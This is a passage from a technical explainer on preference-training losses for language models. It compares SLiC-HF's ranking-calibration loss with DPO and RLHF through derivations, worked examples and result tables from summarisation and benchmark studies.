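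He and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy imperfectly predicts the quality of the pairs it produces. On RewardBench, which tests agreement with known preferences, a specialised reward model scored 94.3 and Llama scored 84.0. Yet the policy trained on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average.

### The knockout tournament

A ranking model gives no scores to sort by, so SLiC-HF runs a knockout tournament. With four candidates, it might go like this:

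| Round | Comparison | Winner | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁ and c₂ | c₁ | c₁ preferred to c₂ |
| 1 | c₃ and c₄ | c₄ | c₄ preferred to c₃ |
| 2 | c₁ and c₄ | c₄ | c₄ preferred to c₁ |

In a knockout tournament, each comparison produces one pair, so four candidates yield three pairs and a winner. Eight candidates need seven comparisons, while comparing every candidate with every other would need 28. The winner of the eight appears in three pairs, always as the preferred output, and the four first-round losers appear once each, as the dispreferred output. First-round pairs are random draws from the base policy and later pairs match earlier winners, so the training data contains both ordinary and close comparisons.

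With this shortcut, one wrong judgement can eliminate the best output. If the ranking model were right 73% of the time in each round, the best of eight summaries would win all three rounds only 39% of the time. The model's real accuracy varies with how different the two summaries are. Most of the pairs can still be right when the best output is eliminated, and the loss is calculated for each pair separately.

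The reward model scores all eight summaries, so no tournament is needed. The developer then samples eight pairs from them and treats the higher-scoring summary in each pair as the preferred one.

### Sample-and-rank against direct training

Direct training is almost as simple as further fine-tuning because it needs no sampling and no judge to label the pairs. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues compared it with sample-and-rank and with three kinds of further fine-tuning that ignore the dispreferred outputs. The win rates below show how often the ranking model ranked a method's summary above the human reference summary.

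| Training | Regularisation target | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on human-preferred summaries | – | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further fine-tuning on best of 8, chosen by reward model | – | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| Further fine-tuning on best of 8, chosen by ranking model | – | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| Direct training | reference | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| Sample-and-rank, reward model | reference | 38.4 | 82.42% |
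| Sample-and-rank, reward model | best of 8 | 38.6 | 83.52% |
| Sample-and-rank, ranking model | reference | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| Sample-and-rank, ranking model | best of 8 | 37.5 | 85.51% |

Learning from pairs instead of imitating good outputs makes the biggest difference. Fine-tuning on the sample that the ranking model placed first out of eight reached 65.43%, while the ranking loss, with the same judge and number of samples per post, reached about 86%. With the human comparisons, the difference is even larger, from 51.65% using only the preferred summaries to 82.92% using the pairs. Length may explain some of this, since the models trained on pairs wrote summaries about ten words longer than the other models' summaries and the references, which average 27 words.

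Switching the regularisation target from the human reference to the best sample had little effect. It raised the win rate by 1.1 points with the reward model and lowered it by 0.7 points with the ranking model.

During direct training, the ranking loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. The final win rate doesn't show this problem. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues still needed the ranking model, though only to pick a checkpoint before the summaries grew too long. Sample-and-rank converged without trouble.

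They suspect the problem comes from the source of the human pairs. Other models wrote most of those summaries, and the base policy might rarely produce anything like them. Training on such pairs can change how the policy ranks two unfamiliar texts without controlling what happens to the text it writes itself. With sample-and-rank, at least at the start, the loss acts on outputs the policy is likely to produce. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Training on human-labelled pairs from the base policy could test it, since that would change the source of the outputs while keeping human labels.

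### The same model as labeller and judge

The ranking model labelled the training pairs for the last two rows of the table, selected the checkpoint for direct training, and scored every row. Policies trained on its labels also learn its mistakes, which gives them an unfair advantage when it scores them. This advantage may fully explain their two-to-four-point lead over policies trained on pairs labelled by the reward model.

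A fairer comparison is between direct training, at 82.92%, and sample-and-rank with the reward model and the same regularisation target, at 82.42%. These results are tied, although direct training still benefits from a checkpoint chosen with the same judge used in the test. But the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ranking model and probably shares some of its biases, such as any bias towards long summaries.

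The table therefore can't show which of the two methods writes better summaries. The gain over SFT is too large to be explained by small differences between judges. Human raters confirmed it for sample-and-rank but did not rate direct training. Direct training suits a quick first experiment because it takes less compute. Sample-and-rank is preferable for a longer run, mainly because its output length stays stable.

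### How far apart should the two outputs be?

Sampling takes so little compute that a developer can often make many more pairs than training needs. Most research on which pairs to keep uses DPO, so it applies to the ranking-calibration loss only by analogy.

A common choice is to pair the best sample with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this on four models with 5 to 200 samples per prompt. Increasing the number of samples did not steadily improve the results and often made them worse. For each prompt, they then sorted 200 samples by reward and took seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

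In most cases, the best pairing took the preferred output from two standard deviations above the mean and the other from two below. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on these pairs had a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, about three points higher than when trained on pairs of the best and worst outputs. Pairing outputs from two and one standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of only 34.63%. Best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which suggests that the model learned to spot unusually bad outputs instead of finer differences.

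Their practical recipe takes the best of all the samples as the preferred output and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With 400 samples, it scored 49.1%, against 42.0% for pairing the best with the worst. But best against worst had already scored 48.2% with only five samples, so the recipe mostly avoids the damage from heavy sampling. SLiC-HF uses eight samples and mostly pairs them at random, so extreme pairs should harm it less.

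He et al. also found that moderate gaps worked best. Pairs with a gap of two or three on their ten-point rating scale outperformed pairs with a gap of one by 1.29 points on average, and outperformed pairs with a gap of four or more by 5.42. The quality of the preferred response mattered more. Pairs where it scored at least 8 outperformed those where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this, finding that performance rose steadily with the quality of the preferred response, while changing the quality of the rejected one had no consistent effect. Under sample-and-rank, the preferred response can be no better than the best summary sampled from the base policy.

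### Where should the outputs come from?

*DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets partly by whether both outputs in a pair come from the same source. Sample-and-rank always uses one source, while the human comparisons used in direct training often pair summaries from different models. He and colleagues tested a mixture of four responses from the base policy and four from outside models. Pairing one response from the policy with outside ones scored 1.38 points higher than using only outside responses and 2.56 points higher than using only the policy's own.

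The mixture works only if the preferred response can come from either source. When the policy's own response was always preferred, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 23.37. When the outside response was always preferred, it fell to 15.88, slightly below the untrained base policy. A model can separate such pairs by recognising the source of each response, without learning anything about quality. In the second case, training also lowers the probability of the model's own output in every pair, even when that output is good.

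### Selecting pairs for a particular model

A preference pair that helps train one model may be useless for another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) measures a pair's value to a given model with an influence score, which is the dot product of the loss gradient on that pair and the average gradient on a validation set. A high score means that training on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

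The pairs with the highest influence scores were not the best for training. In a test with DPO on two small models, 5,000 training pairs were split into thirds by influence, and training continued on each third. The loss on test pairs rose with the lowest third and fell steadily with the middle third. With the highest third, it fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting. The proposed explanation is that the validation labels are noisy, so a pair that fits them extremely well may fit the noise.

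Computing influence takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model. A substitute method takes five minutes and uses two simpler scores. One is the difference in the pair's loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation set. The other is the implicit reward margin, which measures how much larger the preferred output's log-probability lead over the other output is under the current model than under the reference model. The method keeps only pairs in the middle range of both scores.

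They tested this selection with a version of the SLiC loss as well as with DPO:

L = max(0, 1 − β [log (P(y+|x) / P_ref(y+|x)) − log (P(y−|x) / P_ref(y−|x))])

P_ref is the reference model's probability. This loss is the same kind of variant as in the LiPO comparison, with the reference model instead of a separate regularisation term. When β is 0.1, the loss reaches zero once the preferred output's lead in log-likelihood has grown by 10. The table shows the win rates of two 8-billion-parameter models trained with this loss against their own SFT versions. A language model judged the outputs, with a correction for length.

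| Pairs used | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, AlpacaEval | Qwen3, UltraFeedback | Qwen3, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.7% | 72.1% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Random 64% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 73.6% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| 64% from the middle range | 79.5% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.6% |
| Pairs the middle-range rule dropped | 60.1% | 59.4% | 56.7% | 55.8% |

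Dropping about a third of the pairs improved both models. Training on a random 64% did not give the same gains, so the choice of pairs mattered. The advantage over an ordinary reward model was large for Llama but only one or two points for Qwen. The method also uses 12,227 validation pairs that the other runs do not use. These pairs do not have to be very clean, since the method still beat training on all the data in many cases after Zhang and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the validation labels.

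Another selection rule keeps harder pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small implicit reward margins, on the grounds that they produce larger gradients. The ranking-calibration loss already has part of this effect, because a pair that has reached the margin no longer affects the ranking term. But it does not distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones, and a wrong label can keep training the model toward the worse output for the rest of the run. The middle-range rule is meant to remove both extremes.

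Any selection made before training can also go out of date. In long reasoning tasks, *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) found that the ranking of pairs by usefulness changed substantially between checkpoints. It proposes refreshing the selection periodically. This would not require new outputs, so it could work with a fixed set of SLiC-HF samples.

### Choosing what to label

These methods assume that labels already exist or that a model can supply them cheaply. When people do the labelling, it makes sense to generate many outputs and choose which pairs to show them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out a rule for this under DPO. They measured how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty. With n labelled pairs, and under simplifying assumptions, this shortfall is at most

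(C / n) × tr(I Σ⁻¹)

Here C is a constant and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I describes how much each change in the model's parameters alters its output probabilities, and Σ describes how well the chosen pairs test each change. The expression is large when the pairs barely test a change that strongly affects those probabilities. The researchers also proved a lower bound of the same form, so choosing better pairs is the only way to reduce this part of the shortfall without collecting more labels.

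In simulations, sampling outputs in proportion to their probability under the base policy worked badly, and even uniform sampling did better. The outputs a model generates most often aren't necessarily the most informative to compare. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the proposed rule for selecting pairs beat an arbitrary selection of the same size at both 50% and 60% of the 160,800 available pairs.

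The number of candidates per prompt also affects the judge's training. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied reward models trained on pairs containing the best of N outputs and either the worst or a random one. A larger N makes the difference within each pair clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling outputs. In one test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but needed twice as many generated outputs. A developer who pays people for labels should therefore use more candidates per pair, while one with a cheap automatic labeller can use fewer candidates and more pairs.

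## What the ranking loss aims at, compared with RLHF and DPO

The ranking-calibration loss and RLHF both use comparisons between outputs, but they would not produce the same model even with perfect labels and unlimited training. RLHF with a KL penalty has an exact solution that determines the probability of every possible output, whereas the ranking loss only requires the model to make the preferred output more probable than the other by a margin. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs as SLiC-HF does, but its loss is derived from RLHF's exact solution.

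### The target policy

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the average reward of the policy's outputs minus the KL penalty:

J(P) = Σ P(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log (P(y|x) / P_ref(y|x))]

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and P_ref is the reference model's probability. The distribution that maximises J is the target policy:

P*(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward:

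r(x,y) = β log (P*(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Putting this into J cancels P_ref and leaves

J(P) = β log Z(x) − β KL(P ‖ P*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when P equals P*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs:

| Reference probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
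|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, the highest-reward output is still not the most probable one, because the base policy rarely generates it. Halving β gives the reward more weight. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward output. The target approaches the base policy as β grows.

Z(x) drops out when the formula compares two outputs, A and B:

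log P*(A|x) − log P*(B|x) = [log P_ref(A|x) − log P_ref(B|x)] + [r(x,A) − r(x,B)] / β

The target gap is therefore the starting gap plus the difference in reward divided by β. The ranking-calibration loss uses neither of these quantities.

### From the target policy to DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible text. DPO gets around this because the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Write G for the gap log P(y+|x) − log P(y−|x) in the model being trained, and G_ref for the same gap in the reference model. At the target policy, the difference in reward is β(G − G_ref), so the probability that a rater prefers y+ is 1/(1 + e^(−β(G − G_ref))). DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

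L = log(1 + e^(−β(G − G_ref)))

This loss needs no reward model, value model or fresh samples. G_ref never changes, so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training starts and then remove the reference model from memory.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) works through an example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The preferred answer compares entangled particles to a pair of magic coins, and the other gives a textbook definition. Training has raised the log-likelihood of the coin answer from −16.1 in the reference model to −15.3, and lowered that of the definition from −12.5 to −12.8. The gap, preferred minus rejected, has therefore risen from −3.6 to −2.5. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to log(1 + e^(−0.11)), or 0.64, although the model still gives the definition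 the higher likelihood. The SLiC-HF ranking loss with δ = 1 would be 3.5 for the same pair.

DPO reaches the RLHF target only if the labels reflect how strongly people prefer one output. Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by 1 and many raters compare the two. About 73% of them should choose A, and the average DPO loss over their answers is lowest when the model's formula also gives 73%. That happens when β(G − G_ref) = 1, which is the target gap. But most datasets have only one label per pair. If that label favors A, the loss on the pair keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows. In practice, the other pairs, a small learning rate and a short training run limit the gap.

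### Logistic regression and the support vector machine

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, place SLiC and DPO in one framework by treating both as classifiers. Each classifier uses the gap in log-likelihood between two outputs to predict which one people preferred. In this framework, DPO is a logistic regression, which fits the probability of a label with a smooth curve. SLiC is close to a support vector machine, which penalises a pair only if it lies on the wrong side of a boundary or within a margin of it. This penalty, the hinge loss, falls linearly to zero at the edge of the margin.

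This comparison suggests a third loss, which keeps SLiC's hinge but measures the gap relative to the reference model. Liu and colleagues call it hinge-norm:

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Reaches zero when |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−γ(G − G_ref))) | never |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − γG) | G = 1/γ |
| Hinge-norm | max(0, 1 − γ(G − G_ref)) | G = G_ref + 1/γ |

The hinge loss in the second row is the ranking-calibration loss divided by its margin δ, so γ = 1/δ. In DPO, γ equals β. Liu and colleagues separate the two, so that β sets how far the target policy lies from the base policy and γ sets how sharply the loss penalises misordered pairs. They used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, which corresponds to a log-likelihood margin of 20, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF.

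SLiC-HF does not exactly match a support vector machine, because it also has a regularisation term. Liu and colleagues left that term out of their versions after finding that it did not significantly improve the results.

The shape of the loss function affects what a model can learn from disagreement among raters. Suppose 51% of raters prefer the first output in one pair and 99% prefer it in another. The average logistic loss is lowest when γ(G − G_ref) is 0.04 for the first pair and 4.6 for the second, while the average hinge-norm loss is lowest at 1 for both. The hinge pushes the gap to the margin in favor of the output most raters prefer, however large the majority is. Collecting more labels per pair would identify the majority preference more reliably, but the model still would not learn the size of the majority. The original SLiC hinge has the same limitation, with its average loss lowest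 at G = δ.

### One pair, three different goals

Suppose the base policy gives output A a log-likelihood of −40 and output B one of −30, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5. The log-likelihood gap (A minus B) starts at −10, and the reward difference adds 1/0.5 = 2, so RLHF's target gap is −8. B is about 22,000 times as probable as A at the start and still about 3,000 times as probable at RLHF's target. The ranking-calibration loss with δ = 1 requires a gap of +1, where A is 2.7 times as probable as B.

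For RLHF to ask for the same gap of +1, the difference in reward would have to be 5.5, which means that 99.6% of raters would choose A. Varying the starting gap and the reward separately shows what each loss responds to. The hinge-norm margin here is 2, to match a reward difference of 1:

| Starting gap | Reward difference | RLHF target gap | SLiC, δ = 1 | Hinge-norm, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
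| −10 | 1 | −8 | +1 | −8 |
| −10 | 3 | −4 | +1 | −8 |
| 0 | 1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| +5 | 1 | +7 | already met | +7 |

SLiC's requirement is the same in every row. Hinge-norm's requirement depends on the starting gap but not on the strength of the preference. In the last row, SLiC requires less than RLHF because the pair is already past the margin, so the ranking term has no effect on it.

The starting gap often has little to do with quality. The whole gap of 10 could come from A being longer than B. SLiC would still have to overcome it, while RLHF leaves it in place and adds the effect of the reward. SLiC can therefore change the model a great deal to satisfy a mild preference. Reducing the margin δ does not fix this, because it only lowers the requirement from +1 towards zero.

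RLHF's target, however, is not calibrated in the sense of the 2022 SLiC work, where likelihoods rank outputs by quality. A model that exactly matched RLHF's target would still give B the higher likelihood, so a beam search comparing A with B would choose B. SLiC's requirement makes sense for a developer who picks outputs by likelihood, but less sense for one who samples from the model and wants to keep most of the base policy's behavior.

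### Is a negative target gap a failure?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only when the target gap is positive for every pair in the data. In the notation above, their condition is

G_ref > −[r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)] / β

The pair with a starting gap of −10 violates it, because −10 is below −2. According to Yang and colleagues, in such cases DPO optimises an advantage over the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences. A policy can lower its loss by moving the gap from −10 to −8 while still favouring the output people rejected. Yang and colleagues call the region between the starting gap and zero the "undesirable solution space".

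They also argue that a model can get stuck there. The strength of DPO's push on a pair is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(β(G − G_ref))), which shrinks as the gap grows. In the example, this factor is 0.50 at the start, 0.27 at a gap of −8, and 0.007 at a gap of zero, when the two outputs are level. With β at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used to count violations, it would have fallen only to 0.27 by then.

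But a gap of −8 is optimal under the KL penalty. A developer who chooses β = 0.5 has decided that a reward difference of 1 should change the gap by 2 and no more. PPO would also stop at −8 if it worked perfectly. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF's result in such cases is the optimal trade-off between reward and the penalty, and that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the gap.

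Their remaining argument is that DPO's loss keeps falling beyond RLHF's target. That is true when each pair has one fixed label, regardless of the target's sign. For the pair in the table with a target gap of +2, raising the gap to 3 also lowers the DPO loss, so DPO overshoots there too. The proof that the two methods differ when the condition fails relies on the loss falling as the gap rises slightly above the target, which also happens when the target is positive. The proof that they agree when the condition holds relies instead on labels following the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and under that assumption they would agree for negative targets too. Whether DPO reaches RLHF's target depends on how well the labels reflect the strength of preferences, and a positive gap is neither necessary nor sufficient.

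The paper's measurements are more useful than its theorem. For Llama 3 8B Instruct with β at 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a public preference dataset violated the condition. The reward shifted the target gap by only 0.20 on average, while the starting gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69. The share of violations is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gave the preferred response the lower likelihood. A share near half is unsurprising for long responses of different lengths. The figures also show how much SLiC and RLHF can differ on real data. SLiC's fixed margin of 1 requires moving many gaps by dozens of units, while the reward in RLHF calls for an average shift of a fraction of a unit.

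Yang and colleagues then tested what happens with a bad reference model. They fine-tuned Llama on the *rejected* responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and ran preference training from there on the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own loss, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO subtracts an extra margin inside DPO's formula:

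L = log(1 + e^(−β(G − G_ref) + m)), where m = c (1/P_ref(y+|x) + 1/P_ref(y−|x))

This is good evidence that staying close to a bad model hurts performance. It doesn't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because a KL penalty would also keep PPO close to the bad model, and the comparison didn't include PPO. Removing the negative gaps does not seem to explain CPO's success. When Yang and colleagues set negative values of G_ref to zero and ran ordinary DPO on the undamaged model, the win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO.

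Another possible explanation is the size of CPO's margin. With log-likelihoods of −40 and −30 and the paper's c = 0.25, the formula gives a margin of about 6 × 10¹⁶. Unless the software rescales it, the loss pushes every such pair apart at full strength throughout training. CPO may then do better simply because it moves the trained model further from the reference model, which would help most when the reference model is bad.

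### When both likelihoods fall

SLiC's ranking term, DPO and hinge-norm all depend on the model only through the gap G. If the log-likelihood of the preferred output A falls from −40 to −45 while B's falls from −30 to −60, G rises from −10 to +15. The SLiC ranking loss drops from 11 to zero, even though A is now about 150 times less probable. Researchers call this likelihood displacement because the lost probability must go to other outputs, which may be better or worse than A or B.

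This can happen even though every gradient step tries to raise A, because the two outputs share the model's parameters and often many of the same words. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. For a small step of size η on the ranking loss, to a first approximation:

- log P(y+|x) changes by η (‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)
- log P(y−|x) changes by η (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)
- the gap G changes by η ‖g₊ − g₋‖²

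The last quantity is never negative, so the gap does not shrink. But the preferred output becomes less likely whenever g₊·g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖². For instance, if g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then g₊·g₋ is 1.6. The preferred output's log-likelihood falls by 0.6η, the other output's falls by 2.4η, and the gap grows by 1.8η. This is most likely when the outputs are similar, because their gradients point in similar directions.

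DPO's reference model does not prevent it. G_ref is constant for each pair, so it changes the size of a step but not its direction. According to Yang and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and often yield policies that give even preferred responses almost no probability. SLiC is partly protected because its ranking term switches off once a pair reaches the margin. This protection is weak for a pair that starts at −10, because it is still far from the margin.

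But an output's likelihood can fall for good reason. In the earlier example with three outputs, the middle one has a higher reward than the first, yet with β at 0.5 its target probability under RLHF drops from 0.30 to 0.27 because a better output exists. Displacement under a pairwise loss is a problem because nothing in the loss directs the lost probability to better outputs.

SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term works against displacement by raising the likelihood of y_ref. If y_ref is the preferred output, the term adds ηλ‖g₊‖² to the change in that output's log-likelihood. In the numerical example, λ would have to exceed 0.6 to stop that log-likelihood from falling. If y_ref is a human reference, the term raises the preferred output's likelihood only to the extent that the two texts' gradients align, but it still keeps probability on at least one good output.

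Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, build a loss around this problem. It has three parts, and the first two resemble SLiC-HF:

1. A term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response, with a weight of 0.1. This is the cross-entropy term with y_ref set to the preferred response.
2. A hinge on the gap between the two responses, using average log-probability per token and a margin of 1.5. A smooth factor reduces its effect as the gap passes 1.0.
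3. A penalty on very low token probabilities in the *rejected* response. Rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so driving their tokens towards zero could damage the model's general writing.

They trained Gemma 3 4B with the full loss and with one part removed at a time. MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that a language model marks out of ten, gave these scores:

| Version | MT-Bench |
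|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.71 |
| DPO | 5.15 |
| Full SLIME | 6.15 |
| Without the preferred-response term | 5.21 |
| Without the rejected-response penalty | 5.74 |
| Without the smooth factor | 5.80 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 |

Removing the preferred-response term lowered scores the most and eliminated nearly all of SLIME's lead over DPO. This fits the displacement explanation, but the evidence is indirect because Afanasyev and Iov report benchmark scores, not likelihoods. They also used a single random seed. On Llama 3.2 3B, SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench but scored 9.7 against DPO's 11.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

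Displacement may also help explain why BRIO needed this term while SLiC and the versions by Liu and colleagues largely did not. The term should matter most when training has to change the gaps a lot or when the two outputs are very similar. None of these experiments varied those factors, so this remains a guess. Developers could check for displacement by logging the average likelihood of the preferred outputs during training, which adds almost no overhead.

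### Two losses called SLiC

The name "SLiC" now refers to two different losses. The original SLiC-HF loss has no reference model, while the hinge-norm loss has one inside the hinge. Roitman calls the hinge-norm loss a "SLiC-HF loss" and links it to the "hinge" setting in TRL, a widely used open-source library for preference training. The SLiC versions in *LiPO* and in the work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues are also hinge-norm losses.

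At the start of training, G equals G_ref, so every pair has the same hinge-norm loss and contributes a gradient. Under SLiC-HF's original loss, a pair that the base policy already orders correctly by at least δ contributes none, and a pair with a large negative gap has a large loss. The two margins are not interchangeable, because the hinge-norm margin sets how much the gap must *grow*, while SLiC-HF's δ sets how large the gap itself must be.

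The meaning of a result labelled SLiC-HF therefore depends on which formula was used. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, also on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a method with that label had a length-corrected win rate of 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 13.5% for the starting model. If that run used the original formula, the result is evidence against requiring an outright lead for the preferred response, the property that Yang and colleagues find missing in DPO. If it used the hinge-norm formula, the result is evidence against the hinge itself, and would be hard to reconcile with the small differences between the SLiC version and DPO in *LiPO*.

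### Twenty losses on grade-school maths

A controlled study suggests that the hinge loss and DPO perform about equally well. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses, including these two, using the same data and optimiser throughout and five random seeds for each loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at 7,473 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the trained models were scored on exact answers to 1,319 others.

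Models trained with DPO solved 49.76% of the test problems, and those trained with the hinge loss solved 49.87%. This 0.11-point difference is far smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was over two points for both losses. No loss was significantly better than DPO after correction for 19 comparisons. ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT in one stage, had the highest score at 53.89%. SimPO, which uses average log-probability per token and no reference model, scored 38.23%, significantly worse than DPO.

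Li concludes that developers gain little by changing the loss and can safely use plain DPO. That seems right as a default when choosing between a hinge and a logistic loss. But the hinge in this study includes the reference model, so the result does not cover the original SLiC loss or its regularisation term.

The study is also too small to rule out modest differences. The reported spread implies a 95% interval of about −3.3 to +3.5 points for the hinge's advantage over DPO, and ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant in the corrected test. The interval may also be too narrow, because a bug kept the training data in the same order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Li later fixed the bug and reran SFT and four preference losses, but not the hinge. All 20 losses used their published default settings, which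 may suit some of them better than others.

The study is even weaker evidence about human preferences. A maths answer is right or wrong, so the pairs contain no mild preferences, disagreements between raters or judgements of tone. These are the cases where the starting gap and the strength of a preference should make the losses diverge. Results also changed with the task and the size of the model. Five methods, including SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on a harder set of maths problems. SimPO came last among the main preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

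## Summarisation: ranking calibration against PPO

The main evidence that a ranking-calibration loss can replace PPO comes from summaries of Reddit posts. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare SLiC-HF's summaries with those of simpler fine-tuned models, and then with those of OpenAI's PPO model. SLiC-HF did at least as well as PPO, and its training setup was much simpler. But the two systems differed in so many ways that the result is only weak evidence about the loss itself.

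### The four-way test

The first test used 100 posts, each with four summaries: the human reference, one from the SFT model, one from the same model after further fine-tuning on its best samples, and one from SLiC-HF. The SLiC-HF model was the sample-and-rank version, which used the ranking model to label samples and the best samples as regularisation targets. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each post's summaries, which appeared in random order without the systems' names. They rated each summary from 1 to 5, marked whether everything in it agreed with the post, and picked the best. The researchers averaged the ratings and chose the best summary by majority vote.

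| | Reference | SFT | Further fine-tuning | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Marked as factual | 94.16% | 94.85% | 94.85% | 96.56% |

There was no preference on the remaining 4% of posts. Using three raters reduces noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that, in OpenAI's data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

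SLiC-HF's lead is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 posts. But its 1.7-point lead in factual accuracy could be due to chance, since it amounts to about five judgements out of 300.

The quality ratings also put the four systems in the same order as the ranking model's win rates. That matters because the ranking model had labelled the training pairs, so SLiC-HF might have learned to please that model alone. The workers were less impressed by further fine-tuning. The ranking model preferred its summaries to the references 65% of the time, yet the workers chose the reference as best more often. (The two fine-tuned models may have split some votes between them.)

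To check whether SLiC-HF's longer summaries explained the result, the researchers grouped summaries by their length relative to the reference and compared average quality within each group. SLiC-HF still scored higher than both fine-tuned models, so length alone can't explain its gain over them.

### Against OpenAI's stored summaries

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used the summaries that OpenAI had released from its own 6-billion-parameter PPO model instead of training one themselves. They explain that PPO is difficult to implement correctly and tune. Using OpenAI's summaries protects the comparison from a badly tuned baseline, but it also meant that they could not change one part of the system at a time.

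They ran three head-to-head tests, the first of which compared the two SFT models to see whether the systems had started level.

| Google's model (770M) | Words | OpenAI's model (6B) | Words | Win rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.7 | SFT | 24.6 | 56% to 44% | 3.59 to 3.48 |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | 36.9 | PPO | 33.0 | 66% to 34% | 3.85 to 3.61 |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | 38.4 | PPO | 33.0 | 56% to 44% | 3.78 to 3.70 |

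Only the second result is statistically significant. The third is the closer comparison with PPO, because in it both systems learned from a model that scores one summary at a time. SLiC-HF won that test by the same margin that its SFT model already had over OpenAI's. Taken at face value, these margins suggest that the two kinds of preference training improved their starting models by about the same amount.

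However, a non-significant difference does not prove that the systems are equal. If these tests also used 100 posts, which the paper does not specify, a 56% result would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 46% to 66%. The ten-point difference between the two SLiC-HF versions could also be due to chance, so the tests do not establish that the ranking model trains a better policy than the reward model.

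### Length accounts for much of the lead

SLiC-HF's summaries were 12% longer than PPO's with the ranking model and 16% longer with the reward model. At similar relative lengths, SLiC-HF and PPO performed about equally well. This length effect also applies to the 66% result, so the evidence supports parity better than it supports a two-to-one win.

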